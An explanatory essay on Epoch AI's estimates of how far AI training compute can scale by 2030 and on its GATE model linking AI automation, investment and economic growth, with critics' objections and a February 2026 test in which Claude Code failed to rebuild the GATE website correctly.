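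The team judged a training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible, and extending the historical trend gives the same figure. But the team did not predict such a run, because companies would still have to choose to pay for it.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost about $200 billion. A three-month run of that size would need 30 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost $900 billion at the 2024 price of $30,000 each. If chips get 44% faster and 10% more expensive each year, that cost would fall about fivefold in six years. A run twice as long would need half as many chips.

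The industry already spends more than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, though that pays for many companies' data centres, not one cluster. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Spending may not be able to keep growing at this pace. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that it can't beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

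An appendix to the 2024 report argues that much larger sums could be worthwhile for society as a whole. It assumes that consumption stays flat until AI automates nearly all work, and is unlimited afterwards. It then asks what share of consumption people would give up every year to bring that moment forward from 30 years away to 20. The welfare of each year is -1 divided by consumption, and each year counts 2% less than the one before. Unlimited consumption therefore scores zero, the highest possible value, and only the years of waiting affect the total. The share of consumption that people would keep is:

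(1 - 0.98^21) / (1 - 0.98^31) ≈ 0.74

They would give up the other 26%, or about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States.

The result does not depend much on the extreme assumption of unlimited consumption. The same method would give 24% if consumption rose tenfold and stayed there, and 15% if it only doubled. The choice of welfare formula matters more. If welfare were the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, a tenfold rise would justify giving up 55%, and unlimited consumption would justify almost any sacrifice.

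The argument also rests on the assumptions that the money would buy the ten years and that the people who pay are the ones who benefit. A company deciding whether to build a $200 billion cluster cannot be sure of either.

### The shift to reinforcement learning and inference

The 2024 calculations describe a training run that is almost entirely pretraining. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from this later stage of training.

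This makes human text less of a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the example of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's reinforcement learning started from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and produced trillions of tokens of training data.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the run writing answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and at most about 20% in reinforcement learning. The 2024 report assumed 40% throughout. Denain and Wu also found that final training runs made up 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic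 data and other research, so a $200 billion cluster would probably be used much of the time for work other than the largest run.

Developers may also gain more from running models for longer than from training them further. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that pretraining has grown little since GPT-4. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. If so, a 2e29 FLOP training run could be feasible but still a poor use of the chips.

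Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's estimate relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. It also finds that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December 2025, it took 5 million tokens and cost about a third as much.

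### Whether data is running out

Training sets for language models have grown 2.7x a year. At that rate, they would grow from 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024 to 500 trillion around the beginning of 2028. That is within Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all public human text.

The evidence for synthetic data is stronger than it was in 2024. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2025 in which mixing in about 30% rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a model can write new documents based on a fixed collection and learn more from them than from the collection alone. Both methods start from human text, so they extend the existing supply rather than replace it. *Continually self-improving AI* still predicts that the largest models will be severely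 undertrained for lack of data.

### The 2025 verdict

*AI in 2030* re-examined the same limits a year after the original report and found that none would clearly prevent further scaling. Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use about 1e29 FLOP, half the 2024 figure, on clusters that would again cost about $200 billion. It described this as 1,000 times the compute of leading models at the time, which implies that those models used 1e26 FLOP, only a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

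The report concluded that human text might run out before 2030 but that synthetic data or images and video could fill the gap. For example, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 37 trillion a year. That is less than 5% of what a 2e29 FLOP training run needs under the Chinchilla rule, so developers relying on synthetic data alone would have to generate far more.

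*AI in 2030* treats investment as the largest uncertainty, whereas the 2024 report put power first among the technical limits. It also predicts that training runs will stop getting longer, citing reports that they have settled at around two months. Training would then hit the latency wall at a lower level of compute. With two months instead of nine, the 700-trillion-parameter example would fall to about 6e30 FLOP, and the cap for the 300-million-chip cluster would fall from 7e30 to a little under 1e30, only a few times the 2030 target.

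## GATE, a model of how AI automation feeds economic growth

The 2024 team estimated how large a training run could get, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, includes that investment decision. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and technical progress instead of fixing them in advance.

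An appendix to *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) lists who did what. Ege Erdil started the project, built the early prototype and played a central role in the modelling ideas. Roldán "led the engineering efforts, overseeing the technical development of the model", and Matej Vrzala implemented the interactive website. Epoch AI's online documentation gives Roldán a weaker credit, for having "provided technical support". Neither credits him with the economic theory or the choice of assumptions.

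### The loop

The world economy in GATE spends part of its output on AI chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This spending increases the stock of effective compute. Some of the compute trains AI that can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs AI workers. Their work raises gross world product, and part of the increase pays for the next round of investment. Davidson's takeoff model has a similar loop, but GATE adds a decision-maker who looks ahead and chooses how much to invest.

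Better algorithms make every existing chip more productive, while better chip designs improve only chips built later. Under the default settings, increasing the world's stock of chips by half within a year costs almost four times the added chips' ordinary price, and doubling the stock in a year costs ten times. Chips also wear out at 30% a year.

### From compute to automated tasks

GATE treats all the work in the economy as a range of tasks, ordered by how much compute AI needs to learn them. At the start, AI can do 10% of them. Between a starting point and the full-automation threshold, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

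share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C - log C_start) / (log C_full - log C_start)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward for inference. The default threshold, C_full, is 10^36.5 (about 3e36) FLOP. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The team considered values from 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP plausible.

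The largest training run at the start uses 5e25 FLOP, which is 10.8 powers of ten below the threshold. By default, the FLOP gap covers 55% of that distance, or 5.9 powers of ten, so automation starts to rise at about 4e30 FLOP. Each further power of ten automates about another 15% of all tasks.

Under the default settings, the adjustment for inference lets up to 100,000 times more inference substitute for about 300 times more training. A training run of 2e29 FLOP, the 2024 report's target for 2030, therefore counts as about 6e31 FLOP. That is enough to automate 29% of tasks, even if algorithms do not improve.

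Even after AI becomes able to do a task, running it takes compute. The minimum for one AI worker ranges from 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 1e24 for the hardest. The first figure comes from software that reads printed characters, and the second from an estimate of the brain's computing power. The team estimates that an H100 performs about 3e22 FLOP a year, so one chip could replace 30 million people at the easiest task, while one AI worker at the hardest would need about 30 chips.

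### From automated tasks to output

With the default settings, the production function is:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is gross world product, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. L is the combined labour of people and AI:

L = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the number of workers on a task, human and AI together. The substitution parameter, ρ, is -0.65 by default. Because it is negative, a shortage of labour on some tasks holds back the whole economy, however much labour the others have. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The team took the default from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, not how easily one task replaces another.

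Suppose that people do all the work at first, and AI then supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks while capital stays fixed. For those tasks x^ρ falls to zero, so the average falls to two-thirds:

L = (2/3)^(-1/0.65) ≈ 1.87

Y = 1.87^0.65 = 1.5

Output rises by only half if the displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1.5 times as many people, L rises to 2.8 and output rises to 1.95 times its old level. The same calculation for other shares gives:

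| Tasks with unlimited AI labour | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5x | 1.95x |
| Half | 2x | 3.1x |
| 90% | 10x | 45x |

Growth in GATE speeds up as automation advances because automating the last tasks raises output the most. But early automation can also bring very fast growth if it happens quickly. With plentiful AI labour and workers who can move to other tasks, going from 10% of tasks automated to 30% raises output by about half. If this took two years, the economy would grow 23% a year.

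### How the model chooses investment

An imagined social planner makes every decision in GATE. The planner knows how automation will unfold and tries to maximize total welfare over time, counting each year's welfare about 5% less than the year before's. As in the 2024 report's argument for investment, the welfare from consumption has an upper limit.

Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and algorithm research, and divides compute between training and inference. Each set of shares must add up to 100%, so the planner has four free choices for output and one for compute each year, or 800 over 160 simulated years.

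No formula gives the best values, so the program uses gradient descent. It starts with a guess, simulates the economy and calculates total welfare. It then changes all the values slightly in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats this until further changes make little difference or it reaches a set number of steps. The team uses only the first 80 years of the result, because the simulation has to stop somewhere and its last decades are less reliable.

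This method can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. The team added two checks, one of which solves a simpler version of the problem and tests whether the resulting plan does better. The appendix on the solver still contains a bracketed drafting note with a suggestion to explain how the solver avoids getting stuck. In a shorter guide to the website, Epoch AI advises users who see an odd result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result changes a lot.

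### The default results

With the default settings, the world economy in GATE grows by about 23% in 2027, compared with a historical average of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who co-authored GATE, called the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and said the model was meant for qualitative insights. They were surprised by how early growth took off in the model. It could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and it passed 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, when AI could do 50% to 70% of tasks.

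The planner also invests far more than anyone actually does. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), put default investment at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho later gave a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, which is at least 25 times the industry's actual annual rate of capital spending in May 2026.

Potlogea and Ho explained the result by pointing to the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide, much of which AI could capture after full automation. Reaching full automation sooner could therefore justify a huge investment, as the 2024 report had argued. They took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that investors might see something the model leaves out.

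The second explanation deserves at least as much weight. The planner knows that full automation is possible and roughly what it will take, while investors know neither. Since the 2027 growth rate depends on this early spending, the model's dates are hard to take seriously. The link between the share of tasks automated and growth depends less on the planner, though it still rests on the assumption that automation moves quickly.

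### Adding doubt and friction

Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to make the model less aggressive. One makes the planner undervalue research, by a factor of eight by default, to reflect that a company's research can also benefit its competitors. Another stops displaced workers from changing tasks.

The third makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. In an example from the documentation, the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once AI automates more than half of all tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility. The paper's formula then gives the other two chances of 60% and 40%, but the documentation lists them as 55% and 45%.

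Potlogea and Ho found that the research add-on barely changed investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty, with even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three add-ons, the economy grew 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

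These tests are less demanding than they look because full automation is always possible in these runs, even though the planner may doubt it. Users can set a lower ceiling, such as 80% of tasks, but according to the documentation, the results before automation reaches the ceiling are usually similar if the ceiling is high enough.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub accepted the planner as a reasonable starting point. He noted that a market economy would make the same choices as the planner if markets were complete and research had no spillovers. But he pointed out that AI research also has harmful side effects, including political instability and the risk of losing control of weapons. Companies ignore these too, so it isn't obvious that they do too little research. Potlogea and Ho agreed that the case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

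### Data, energy and latency

GATE has no limit on training data and no explicit limit on electricity, although the 2024 report covered both. It represents shortages of all kinds by making faster expansion more expensive, and it caps total compute based on how much heat the Earth can shed. The team acknowledged that leaving out data could make the model predict automation too early.

GATE also left out the latency wall. How much this matters depends on how efficient algorithms become. In the model, with the maximum help from inference, AI can do every task after a training run of 1e34 effective FLOP. If algorithms became 10,000 times more efficient, the default ceiling, that run would take 1e30 actual FLOP, which is five times the 2030 target and below the latency wall. If they became only 100 times more efficient, it would take 1e32 actual FLOP, the top of the 2024 range for the latency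 wall.

GATE also assumes that AI can replace people at every task with compute alone, though many physical tasks would need robots. Epoch AI has acknowledged this assumption as one reason for the model's unrealistic results.

### AI that speeds up research

GATE understates growth by holding general technology, the A in its production function, constant. AI in the model therefore never discovers a better drug or a cheaper way to make steel. The team left such discoveries out partly because they could make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation cannot handle.

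Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in a review that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*. He thought the model made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the one he considered most likely. He was unsure whether different settings could fix the problem. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections.

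GATE's equations support his criticism. In the model, research depends on money, and AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. With the default settings, spending ten times as much on algorithms makes them improve only 38% faster. Potlogea and Ho confirmed that the model rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without much economic growth. For algorithms to improve that fast in GATE, the whole economy would have to grow more than 1,000% a year.

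### How tasks fit together

Golub recommended publication and praised the distinction between better chips and better algorithms, which he had not seen in earlier economic models. His main concern was that the model keeps ρ fixed. AI that helps experienced workers today might supervise or replace them later, so the way human and AI work combine should change over time. He thought many of the model's predictions might be fragile if ρ changed. The paper lists the fixed ρ as a limitation, and also notes that the model leaves out new kinds of work for people.

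Golub also disliked the description of AI as labour that an economy can accumulate, because the economy would be accumulating algorithms and chips. In the paper, the team defends the description as a metaphor that is simpler to model and that draws attention to the possibility that AI may eventually do all human work.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin went further in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025). Benzell, who had commented on an earlier version of the model, objected that it uses one number for how well any two tasks can replace each other, even trimming hedges and driving a bus. Both thought the automation curve was arbitrary. When Fradkin changed the FLOP gap setting from 55% to 40%, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could matter so much.

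They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, because productivity would have to rise sharply across the world economy, including in mining and cleaning. Benzell then tried the most pessimistic settings the website allowed for the arrival of full automation and still got 10% growth in 2030. He argued that a planning tool should allow for a future in which growth does not take off.

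Benzell also noted that competing companies duplicate each other's training, which a single planner would avoid. He suggested dividing training compute by five, for the five leading labs, but thought this might delay automation by only a year. Under the default automation function, dividing by five would lower the share of tasks AI can do by about 11 percentage points.

Potlogea and Ho replied in June 2025 that critics had attacked the model from both sides, and that adding bottlenecks until the results looked normal would risk building the answer into the model. They recommended moderate confidence, and considered it a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. This modest conclusion does not depend on the 2027 forecast being right. But it does little to answer Benzell's objection, since a model in which growth nearly always takes off cannot show how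 likely that is.

### Rebuilding the website with AI

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI used the GATE website, which was still live, to test whether AI could do the organisation's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a working copy of the website, given the paper, the original site, the ranges for the settings and descriptions of the graphs. The researcher guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days.

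Claude Code built a working copy of the site, but its economic results were wrong. Growth started at 5% to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation advanced, and returned to 5% to 6% near full automation. The copy also had no way to compare scenarios. The researcher judged it unusable, and gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. Coding tools have improved since February, so the failure is weak evidence of what they can do now.

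The researcher expected the optimiser to be the hardest part to reproduce, because it is numerically unstable and the model has more than 40 parameters. At the time of the test, Epoch AI had shared the code with only a few collaborators. Outsiders could change the settings on the website but could not inspect the code to see whether a strange result came from the economics or from the solver.
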